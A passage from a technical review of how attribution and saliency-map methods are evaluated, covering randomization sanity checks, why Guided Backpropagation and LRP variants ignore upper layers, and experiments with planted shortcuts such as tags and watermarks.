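*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, reported that networks with random weights and trained networks produce visually and quantitatively similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped invent Integrated Gradients, defended the method in *A Note about* and attributed the MNIST result to how the group had compared the maps.

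Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference from the baseline, so when the baseline is black, a black pixel gets a score of 0 from any network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST picture are black, so two maps of the same digit agree on most pixels even if the networks have nothing in common. When the scores are absolute values, these shared zeros rank lowest in both maps and push the rank correlation towards 1. In a simulation with random positive numbers, shared zeros in half of the positions raised the correlation above 0.8.

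When Sundararajan and Taly excluded the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. It could not fall much further because both maps were still multiplied by the same image. Two unrelated random vectors have an average correlation of 0.42 after each is multiplied by the same digit image and converted to absolute values. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the zeros fell in the middle of the ranking and no longer created agreement, and the correlation dropped to 0. Adebayo and colleagues reported results both with and without absolute values in their later paper.

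The scores therefore contain information about the network that a picture of their absolute values hides. This defends the method well but only partly defends how people use it, since they mostly look at the picture. A white watermark on a dark photograph differs greatly from a black baseline, so it will tend to look bright in an absolute-value map of any network, trained or not. Expected Gradients, which DeGrave and colleagues used on their Covid-19 classifiers, has the same kind of multiplier. Bright side markers could therefore stand out in such a map even with random weights. Their experiment of swapping the markers between X-rays is much better evidence that the classifiers relied on the markers.

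Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores separately. In their maps drawn this way, the trained network's scores covered whole strokes of a digit, while the randomized networks' scores were disjointed, and parts of an "8" flipped from positive to negative. The sum of the scores also approached 0 as they randomized the network, but this is hidden when every map is rescaled to the same range, as is usual. They concede that nobody yet knew how viewers interpret such differences.

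*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) computed Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplier to measure the multiplier's effect directly. On an Inception network, removing the multiplier roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomized maps, and the maps looked like noise from the third randomized layer onward.

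They then repeated the test on BERT, a language model, trained further to tell whether a sentence from a film review was positive. The maps from both versions of Integrated Gradients changed after randomization, with a typical similarity near 0. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a word's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. Positive and negative scores cancel in this sum, and the list has no visible outline to preserve. A method that fails the test on photographs may therefore pass it on text.

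### Why some methods ignore the upper layers

Guided Backpropagation has no multiplier, so its failure needs another explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the map is approximately the input image, regardless of the class it is meant to explain.

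The reason is easiest to see for a single small patch y. Each hidden unit has a filter w and contributes to the class score with a weight v. Its ReLU lets it respond only when w and y point in broadly the same direction. The gradient for the patch is the sum of v × w over the active units. With random weights, v is negative as often as positive, so the terms mostly cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the terms with negative v, leaving a sum of filters that all point broadly towards y. The parts of these filters perpendicular to y are random and cancel, so the sum points along y.

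For example, the patch y = (1, 0) activates the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) but not (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If each filter occurs in two units, one with v = 1 and one with v = −1, the gradient is exactly (0, 0). Guided Backpropagation keeps only the units with v = 1 and gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch after rescaling.

This works well in convolutional networks because each filter takes only a few pixels as input, so a moderate number of filters covers all directions. For colour patches of 3 by 3 pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. Even with 70,000 hidden units, a network in which every unit takes the whole picture as input recovered the picture less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

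After training, the map recovers only part of the picture, because the network's lower layers respond mainly to edges and other patterns, so plain areas drop out. When the researchers kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16, a widely used image network, and randomized only the layers above them, the map stayed almost the same. Randomizing the first convolutional layer alone made it blurry. The map therefore depends mostly on what the convolutional layers have learned to detect, and hardly at all on how the upper layers use it.

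Nie and colleagues also tested this without randomizing any weights. They altered a picture of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same, although it was now supposed to explain a different label.

Sixt and colleagues found that several versions of LRP have the same problem, for a different reason. One popular version counts only positive contributions when distributing relevance. Each step back through the network then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices usually approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

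Suppose each layer multiplies the relevance by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The method starts at the top with (1, 0) to explain one class and with (0, 1) to explain another. After one layer, the results are clearly different: (2, 1) and (1, 2). After three layers, they are (14, 13) and (13, 14). Once rescaled for display, the two maps are almost the same, even though they explain different classes.

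To measure this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues passed two random relevance vectors down from the top of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and compared their directions along the way. For nearly all the modified methods, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The exceptions were the basic version of LRP, which keeps contributions of both signs, and DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a reference and lets positive and negative relevance mix. When the researchers removed this mixing from DeepLIFT, it converged like the others, as their theory predicts.

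Sixt and colleagues also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In a picture with a cat and a dog, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. They suggest that few people had noticed this because the usual test pictures contain only one kind of object.

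This does not invalidate every use of LRP. The rule in Lapuschkin and colleagues' paper keeps both signs, and the Fisher vector classifier with the source tag was not a deep network. Some practitioners use the basic rule for the upper layers and a converging one for the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that on VGG-16, changing the weights changes how brightly such maps show each region but not the details within it. New variants still have the problem. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from one, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized.

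Neither proof covers all the methods that fail. The matrix argument does not apply to Guided Backpropagation, whose rule is nonlinear, and Nie and colleagues did not analyse LRP. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a single explanation for both methods. All these methods drop negative terms as they pass the signal backward, which makes the signal at each layer resemble the activity that the input produced there. A resemblance at one layer produces a closer one at the layer below, down to the pixels. This also happens with random weights, so randomizing the weights changes the map little.

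Zheng and colleagues' account makes some predictions that the older ones don't. The proof by Nie and colleagues assumes normally distributed weights, whereas Zheng and colleagues only need weight vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction. They tested another such distribution, with weights spread evenly around a ring, and the maps resembled the input about as much as with normal weights. The resemblance was much poorer when they drew each entry uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes some directions more likely than others.

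In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomizing them, keeping for example only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The maps lost much of their content. They count this against the matrix theory, which they take to predict that no change to the upper layers matters. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the theorem excludes products that end in a column of zeros or in columns at right angles to each other, and deleting nearly all the weights may well produce one of these exceptions.

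Zheng and colleagues conclude that such maps show which information from the input the network uses, and are not importance scores. This would fit the fact that plain backgrounds vanish from the maps of trained networks. But the maps resemble the input most in random networks, which have not learned to use anything, so resemblance alone cannot show that a network uses that information. A map that looks the same for every class also cannot show which class a watermark supports.

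### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task can cause a map to stay the same when the network is randomized, even when the attribution method works correctly. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. If a random network happens to represent the picture reasonably well, its map will highlight the digit, as will a correct map of the trained network. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and what the test pictures contain.

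They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, they erased the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise which pictures were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. They also placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso counted towards the label.

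In all of these tasks, the Guided Backpropagation maps of trained and random networks clearly differed. The trained network's map highlighted whichever object it had been trained to name, the digit or the shape. For the espresso and baboon, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both. The plain gradient did equally well, so the test gave no reason to prefer it to Guided Backpropagation.

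This refutes the general claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model, but not the original finding on ordinary pictures. The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye. The results may also be compatible with those of Nie and colleagues. Each of these networks needed only one of the two objects, so its lower layers could learn to filter out the other, and Guided Backpropagation maps do reflect this filtering. A harder case would be a single network that needs both objects, each for a different answer. The methods failed in the panda experiment and on the cat and dog maps, which come closer to that case.

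The outcome can also depend on the type of network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) tested a variant of Guided Backpropagation on object detectors, which draw boxes around objects. The method's maps for the position of a box edge failed the weight test on one of the detectors.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, raise a more basic objection: a lower similarity after randomization need not mean a better map. Binder and several of the coauthors had helped to develop LRP, one of the methods the test counts against, but their argument can be checked independently. For a patch from map A and the matching patch from map B, SSIM is

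SSIM = (2μᴀμʙ + C₁) / (μᴀ² + μʙ² + C₁) × (2σᴀʙ + C₂) / (σᴀ² + σʙ² + C₂)

where μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance, σᴀʙ the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If both maps are independent random noise, the expected covariance is 0. The second factor is then about C₂ / (σᴀ² + σʙ² + C₂), which is close to 0 when the constant is small compared with the variances. A method that ignored the network and drew new noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their good showing may have nothing to do with sensitivity to the weights.

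Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers of a network are randomized and the lower layers keep their trained weights. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either. A correct map must therefore leave the lake blank before and after randomization. A method that marked the lake only after randomization would look more sensitive to the change, but its map would be wrong.

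Some networks hardly change when one layer is randomized. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which copy activity past a layer unaltered. When the researchers randomized one of its late convolutional layers, the scores for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores. The LRP map also stayed largely the same, as it should if the network still does much the same thing. When they split the map by route, the part through the skip connection was practically unchanged, while the part through the random weights had changed a lot.

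In networks without skip connections, strong activity in the lower layers still tends to dominate, so regions with strong activity usually remain prominent in the map. By a theorem in the paper, if two groups have the same number of units and every unit in one is at least ten times as active as any in the other, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a randomly weighted positive sum is at most about 3%. Zheng and colleagues doubt that strong activity is the main cause. They computed maps from only the strongest 10% of active units in a layer and then only the weakest 10%, and for the upper layers the two maps were practically the same.

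Binder and colleagues had started from a conflict between two tests they ran, the weight test and an occlusion test. The occlusion test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, replacing the regions that each map ranked highest with blurred copies and recording how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which had done badly on the weight test, did best on this one, finding regions that mattered much more to the score than those found by the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients.

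This is serious evidence that the maps are useful for something. It fits the explanation that they highlight whatever activates many units, since covering those parts will disturb almost any decision. But most ImageNet pictures have one main object, so a method that outlined the object regardless of the class would do well at occlusion and still be useless for deciding between the classes. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurred pictures are partly implausible inputs and that covering a region in other ways would give different results. They consider the weight test worse in this respect, because a half-random network is unlike any that people would use.

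That objection doesn't apply to the panda experiment or to the comparison of maps for different classes, because neither changes the trained weights. Maps for two classes should be somewhat similar, since both classes depend on the same lower layers. But nearly identical maps are much harder to justify when the network gives the two classes very different scores.

### What follows from passing or failing

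Researchers have proposed fixes for the test. In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström et al. (2023) propose averaging over repeated samples to reduce the influence of noise. They also propose a version that, instead of using similarity measures, records how much more complex a map becomes once all the weights are random. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops the same two proposals. Binder and colleagues think randomizing from the bottom layer up might be more informative, because it removes the strong lower-layer activity that otherwise persists.

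Another improvement is to add controls. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies the test to a weather model, randomizing all the weights at once with five different random seeds. It compares the trained model's map with the random models' maps, but it also compares the random models' maps with each other, and both kinds of map with the input. These added comparisons help show how much of the similarity between maps comes from the input alone. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both did well, although their results on photographs were mixed.

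*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, pairs the weight test with its converse, which alters a model without changing its behaviour. If the map changes in this second test, the method is too sensitive to the weights, whereas the first test detects methods that are not sensitive enough.

A failed check is most informative when the output has changed, the maps are compared with their signs kept, and the map is still almost identical. Such a map cannot depend on the randomized part of the network. If that part includes the last layer, the map cannot show that the network relies on a watermark to answer "horse" rather than "car". It may still show which patterns the lower layers detect, which is enough for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local patterns are predictive and the scan contains little evidence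 for a competing answer.

Partial similarity is much weaker evidence of a faulty map, since a correct map may also resemble its randomized version because of blank regions, skip connections and strong activity. Binder and colleagues therefore accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map, but reject it as a way to rank the methods that pass.

Passing these tests rules out only one kind of fault. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both of the original tests necessary but not sufficient. Strictly, only the underlying requirement that a map depend on the model is necessary, because the choice of task or similarity measure can make a good method appear to fail. The detector described earlier computes h + 3t, where h stands for the horse and t for the tag. A faulty method might compute the gradient correctly but swap the two scores, giving the horse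 3 and the tag 1. Its output would change with every change to the weights, so it would pass despite ranking the horse above the tag. To catch that error, an experimenter has to know beforehand what the model relies on.

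## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Experimenters can know what a model relies on if they plant the shortcut themselves. They add a mark, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class and train a model. They also train a second model that ignores the mark, and compute attribution maps for both. If an attribution method is useful for finding shortcuts, experimenters should be able to tell the two models apart by their maps.

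A network trained on tagged pictures may have learned to rely on something other than the tag. Experimenters therefore have to show that this network relies on the tag and that the comparison model doesn't. To do this, they add the tag to pictures and record each model's answers. This input intervention establishes whether each model relies on the tag, and the attribution maps are judged against that result.

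### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis. The engineer does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. To find out whether maps would reveal this, they first measured reliance with what they call the spurious score. If j is the class whose training pictures carried the mark, then

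spurious score = P(answer is j after adding the mark | answer was not j before)

Suppose a network assigns 160 untagged test pictures to classes other than j. If adding the tag changes 144 of these answers to j, the spurious score is 144/160 = 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every mark in the study. These thresholds are extremes, and the aeroplane network that made modest use of the padding around its pictures might well have fallen between them.

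The spurious score counts changed answers, whereas a map explains the model's score for a class. If a tag slightly raised the class score in a normal model without changing the answer, a map that attributed some of the score to the tag would be correct, but the experiment would count it as a false alarm.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

The researchers used three tasks: sorting X-rays of hands into five stages of bone development, grading knee arthritis, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the bone task, for example, the letters "MGH" appeared on X-rays of children before puberty.

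The study computed maps with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture. It compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), on which identical maps score 1. The ideal map for a model that relies on the tag gives all the importance to the tag and none to the rest of the picture.

| Maps compared, bone X-rays | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
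|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant model with tag, and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model with tag, and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Normal and reliant models, both with tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal and reliant models, both without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Adebayo and colleagues call the first comparison the Known Spurious Signal Detection Measure. In this comparison, the maps highlighted a tag when the picture contained it and the model relied on it. Guided Backpropagation did best, although it had done badly in the randomization checks.

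The second and third comparisons are versions of their False Alarm Measure, and they undermine the first. The normal model ignored the tag, but its maps also resembled the ideal map. The problem was worst for dogs, where the gradient maps' similarity to the ideal map was 0.71 for the reliant model and 0.76 for the normal model. By this measure, a highlighted tag on a dog picture was no evidence that the network relied on the tag.

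The fourth comparison, the Cause-for-Concern Measure, simulates an engineer who doesn't suspect a tag and has only untagged pictures. High similarity means that the reliant model's maps look normal. Guided Backpropagation's maps clearly did, but the other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by Adebayo and colleagues' own rule of thumb. They still conclude that the maps would not alert the engineer. They may be right, because two normal networks that started from different random weights could easily have gradient maps this different. But the published table doesn't include that comparison, so these scores are hard to interpret.

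The results for stripes were similar to those for tags. For the blurred background, the reliant models' maps hardly resembled the ideal map, with similarities between 0.13 and 0.35 across all tasks and methods. This makes sense, since a blurred background has few edges for a map to pick up. But these figures are uncertain, because another table in the appendix has values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on the bone X-rays, and the paper does not explain the difference.

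The study also covered two kinds of explanation that do not score pixels. One of them, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", which the user defines by supplying examples. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur, and it gave fewer false alarms than the maps. When they tested only medical concepts, the results for models that relied on a shortcut and normal models did not differ significantly, so the results did not reveal that a concept was missing from the tests.

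The other kind of method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the model relied on the tag and the test image had one, more of the top-ranked training images were tagged. But the engineer would have to think to choose a tagged test image and then notice what the top-ranked images had in common.

### What people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend dog breed classifiers for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw an explanation.

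| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the model that relied on the shortcut, and it did so only when given a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these tools are not effective for finding an unknown shortcut.

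The maps may still have made people slightly more doubtful, though not enough to reject the model. People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the reliant model a point lower than the normal one, with or without a warning, while people who saw only predictions did not. But a one-point difference is weak evidence in these data, because people who had been warned and saw only predictions rated the reliant model a point higher than the normal one.

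Two other user studies, both cited by Adebayo and colleagues, also had modest results. In a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited help in predicting its answers on new pictures. In a large study by Nguyen and colleagues, maps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training pictures did.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 people recruited online had to learn to predict a classifier's decisions. While learning, one group saw attribution maps, another saw no explanation, and a third saw maps of whatever stands out to the eye, computed without using the classifier. The third group predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than the group that saw no explanation. The third group is a valuable control because it separates the effect of a map's content from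 the effect of having something extra to look at.

Many studies measure only people's opinions of the maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings can show which maps people find convincing, but not whether people would notice a shortcut.

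### Letting a program read the maps

When people fail to find a shortcut, the maps may contain no trace of it, or people may be unable to see the trace. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to tell these cases apart by replacing the human reader with a trained classifier.

For each planted shortcut, the experiment compared 100 networks that relied on it with 100 that did not, all trained to recognise simple shapes. A second classifier was trained on the maps from 70 networks of each kind to identify from a single map which kind of network produced it. Its accuracy on maps from the remaining 60 networks is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

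The idea comes from information theory. If both kinds of network are equally common, the lowest loss that the second classifier can reach is

lowest loss = 1 − D

in bits, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two collections of maps. If the collections are statistically identical, D is 0 and the classifier can only toss a coin, which costs one bit per map. If they never overlap, D is 1 and the loss can fall to 0. Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead because their classifiers rarely got close to the lowest possible loss.

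In a first test of the score on simulated maps, a perfect method scored 0.823. Its maps marked the stripe for networks that relied on it and the shape for the others. The method couldn't reach 1 because, for pictures of other classes without a stripe, the perfect map is the same for both kinds of network. Maps of pure noise scored 0.512.

The three measures from Adebayo and colleagues barely separated the perfect maps (1.000, 0.991 and 0.990) from the noise (0.965, 0.996 and 0.996). Yet Adebayo and colleagues had found that two images of random noise have an SSIM of almost 0. The noise in the simulation was probably small next to the constants in the SSIM formula, which would push the SSIM towards 1. An SSIM value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the maps and the SSIM of unrelated maps.

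Cardozo and colleagues then used real Integrated Gradients maps and two image datasets, dSprites (2D shapes) and 3dshapes (3D shapes).

| Accuracy in recognising reliant networks | Small square | Stripe | Noise over the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, all pictures | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.717 |
| dSprites, other classes, no shortcut in the picture | 0.590 | 0.689 | 0.610 |
| 3dshapes, all pictures | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
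| 3dshapes, other classes, no shortcut in the picture | 1.00 | 0.997 | 0.984 |

In the last row, the second classifier was almost always right even though the pictures contained no shortcut and belonged to classes unrelated to it. According to Cardozo and colleagues, a person would see nothing in these maps that showed that the network relied on the shortcut. They conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about shortcuts and that researchers should look for ways to extract it.

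This contradicts Adebayo and colleagues less than the two titles suggest. The second classifier was trained on maps from 140 networks that the experimenters had already labelled, 70 that all relied on the same shortcut and 70 that did not. An engineer who has one network and doesn't suspect a particular shortcut has no comparable training data. The method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* needs only two comparison models, but someone must first name the suspected attribute.

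It is also unclear what the second classifier detected. It did better on 3dshapes than the simulated perfect maps would allow, so it must have used something other than a highlighted shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues say they compared networks trained on altered data with networks trained on clean data. Such networks may differ in many ways, such as how well they learned the shapes. To distinguish reliance on a mark from exposure to it, experimenters also need a third group of networks, trained on data in which the mark appears equally often in every class.

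### Watermarks on cats and dogs

For *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the confounded version, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five data splits and five random starts.

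The table shows AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks trained on confounded data had learned the shortcut. They did best on test data where the watermark was still associated with dogs, and much worse where it wasn't. The balanced networks did about equally well on all the test sets. Changing the test data therefore easily distinguished the two kinds of network.

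Clark and colleagues then tested whether maps could do the same. They put the watermark on every test picture and computed maps with and without it, using Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP, Gradient SHAP (an approximation of SHAP) and Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backpropagation. For each map, they calculated

relative importance = (average importance of a watermark pixel) / (average importance of any pixel)

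A value of 1 means that the watermarked area received a share of the total importance equal to its share of the pixels. The watermark covered 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so a value of 2 means that it received about 24% of the total importance.

| Relative importance of the watermark, cat pictures | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
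| Confounded training | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Balanced training | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Training without watermarks | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |

All five methods highlighted the watermark whether or not it was related to the answer during training. An edge detector, which doesn't use a network at all, gave 1.79. The watermark stood out most in the maps of networks trained on images without watermarks.

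Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in relative importance each factor explained. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 42% and 72%, depending on the method and the networks they compared. Whether training had been confounded or balanced explained only 2% or 3%. They got similar results when they put the watermark in a different place on each picture.

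They conclude from this that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous a feature is in the test picture and only slightly what the network has learned. Someone who saw the watermark highlighted would correctly suspect a confounded network of using a shortcut, but would suspect a balanced network just as strongly, even though the watermark did not indicate the answer there.

### Inverting the colours

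In another experiment, Clark and colleagues changed only how they coded the pictures. They reversed the usual coding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information as before, and the networks performed just as well.

The maps changed a great deal. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding a watermark now lowered the relative importance of the area it covered, whichever data the network had been trained on. With Integrated Gradients, the watermark lowered it for networks trained on confounded or balanced data and made no visible difference for the others. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, so the two versions of LRP gave opposite results for the same networks.

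Much of this is explained by the multiplier in these methods, which is a pixel's difference from the baseline. With the usual baseline of 0, a bright watermark pixel coded as 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.9. After the swap, its code and multiplier are both 0.1, because a baseline of 0 is now a white picture instead of a black one. A pale watermark differs less from white than from black, so it gets less credit when the baseline is white.

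This is a serious problem for users, since few of them would expect the coding of colours to decide whether a watermark shows up in the map. But "salience" doesn't describe the effect very well, because the watermark is equally conspicuous to the eye in both versions and its edges are equally sharp. For the methods with a multiplier, the maps seem to be better described as following distance from the baseline. Clark and colleagues come close to this when they note that brightness mattered more than edges.

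They found the same pattern when the shortcut was the lightness of the whole picture. They darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures in a collection of 30,000. The resulting networks had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar pictures but only 0.64 when lightness was no longer correlated with the answer. Regardless of training, most of the methods gave the lightness channel more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, which is again what a multiplier would produce. But Deconvolution, which has no such multiplier, gave extra importance to the lightness of altered pictures only when the network had learned lightness as a shortcut.

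### How far the watermark result reaches

Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every importance score, so their measure could not detect differences in sign. Suppose a confounded network gives the watermark +3 for "dog" on every picture, while a balanced one gives it +3 on half of the pictures and −3 on the other half. Only the first network uses the watermark as evidence for a dog, but the average absolute value is 3 for both. Taking absolute values had also made the results of randomization checks on Integrated Gradients look worse than they were. Whether signed maps would separate the watermark networks is an open question.

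The figure of 3% also makes the difference between the networks look smaller than it is, because it is a share of the variation across many different pictures. With LRP-αβ, adding the watermark to a cat picture raised the relative importance by an average of 1.10 after confounded training and 0.79 after balanced training. Someone with both networks and many pictures could detect this difference, but a developer with only one network could not.

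Another difficulty is that the experiment controlled whether the watermark was informative, not whether the network relied on it. A balanced network may use the watermark as a suppressor, to subtract its effect from the animal underneath. Watermarks also changed the outputs of networks trained without them, whose AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.847 on confounded pictures. By the definition of reliance used here, highlighting the watermark was therefore partly correct. Clark and colleagues did not report anything like the spurious score, which would have measured reliance directly.

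They also used only small networks with three convolutional layers, left the attribution methods at their default settings, and did not test the plain gradient or Grad-CAM. An earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024), covered three network designs. Its maps were often no better than random ones or edge detectors at finding the features that determined the answer, and they differed greatly between designs. The watermark result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one network, though *XAI-TRIS* used different pictures.

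Clark and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the discovery that a horse classifier relied on a source tag in photographs. Their result weakens the evidence from highlighted text. But LRP highlighted the tag for one horse classifier and not for the other, which would be surprising if the maps depended almost entirely on the pictures. Erasing and pasting the tag also confirmed the classifier's reliance on it without using maps. No published reply to Clark and colleagues seems to have appeared by December 2026.

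### Shortcuts of varying strength

Some experimenters plant the same shortcut at several strengths and check whether the explanation changes accordingly. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added a patch to a growing share of the training pictures of dogs, then put the same patch on pictures of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the network called more of these ships dogs, and a larger share of the most important pixels lay inside the patch.

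This result is more favourable than the one for watermarks. However, the method traces predictions back to parts of the training pictures, so a conspicuous patch might account for some of the rise simply because more of those pictures contained it.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) applies the idea to methods that score concepts instead of pixels. As a network comes to rely on a planted shortcut, its accuracy on clean pictures falls, and a good method should give the real concepts less importance. On photographs of celebrities, one version of an existing method, PCBM, gave the real concepts higher scores as clean accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.84. None of the three versions of PCBM tracked reliance consistently on both image collections. The paper's new method did, but the test used only four shortcut strengths.

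A weaker design compares a single model's maps across groups of people. *ViG-Bias* (2024) used a hair-colour classifier whose training photographs linked hair colour with gender. The classifier's Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the face more often for people who did not fit the pattern, such as blond men. The paper takes this as evidence that the maps reveal the shortcut. But blond men tend to have shorter hair than blond women, so a map that just covered the head would include more face and less hair for the men. A comparison with a classifier trained on balanced data would have addressed this.

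### When the verdict depends on the model

Whether an attribution method works can depend on the model, though most of these studies treat the answer as the same for every model. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports different answers for two versions of the same detector.

The detector was meant to recognise AI-generated photographs in product reviews. The data contained a shortcut that nobody had planted, because the real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEG files. The first version's score on held-out pictures fell from 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, to 0.7254 when the researchers converted the generated pictures to WebP.

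The researchers retrained the detector with the generated pictures converted in this way. The new score was 0.9976, but the detector now missed about three quarters of generated pictures in their original format. It had apparently learned to recognise the researchers' own conversion. The shortcut weakened only when they applied the same final conversion to both classes. They found the shortcut by converting files. An attribution map would have had no particular region to highlight, because compression leaves traces all over a picture.

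They then tested 17 maps on two versions of the detector, the one from the first repair and the one they finally selected. They blurred regions of each picture in the order given by the map and recorded how far the detector's score fell. A map passed if this lowered the score more than blurring in a random order did, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. Two of the 17, a blob in the centre of the picture and an edge map, were further controls that did not depend on the detector.

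On the detector from the first repair, no map beat the random map for photographs that AI had partly edited. On the selected detector, 12 of the 17 maps beat it for these photographs, and eight did for fully generated pictures. Neither the two controls nor any version of Grad-CAM ever passed this test. Integrated Gradients passed for both kinds of picture, but methods that cover parts of the image and measure the effect did best.

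The first detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. Its score was so low and steady that blurring any region barely changed it, which left little for a map to explain. An experimenter might have concluded that all the methods were worthless after testing only this detector, or recommended most of them after testing only the other.

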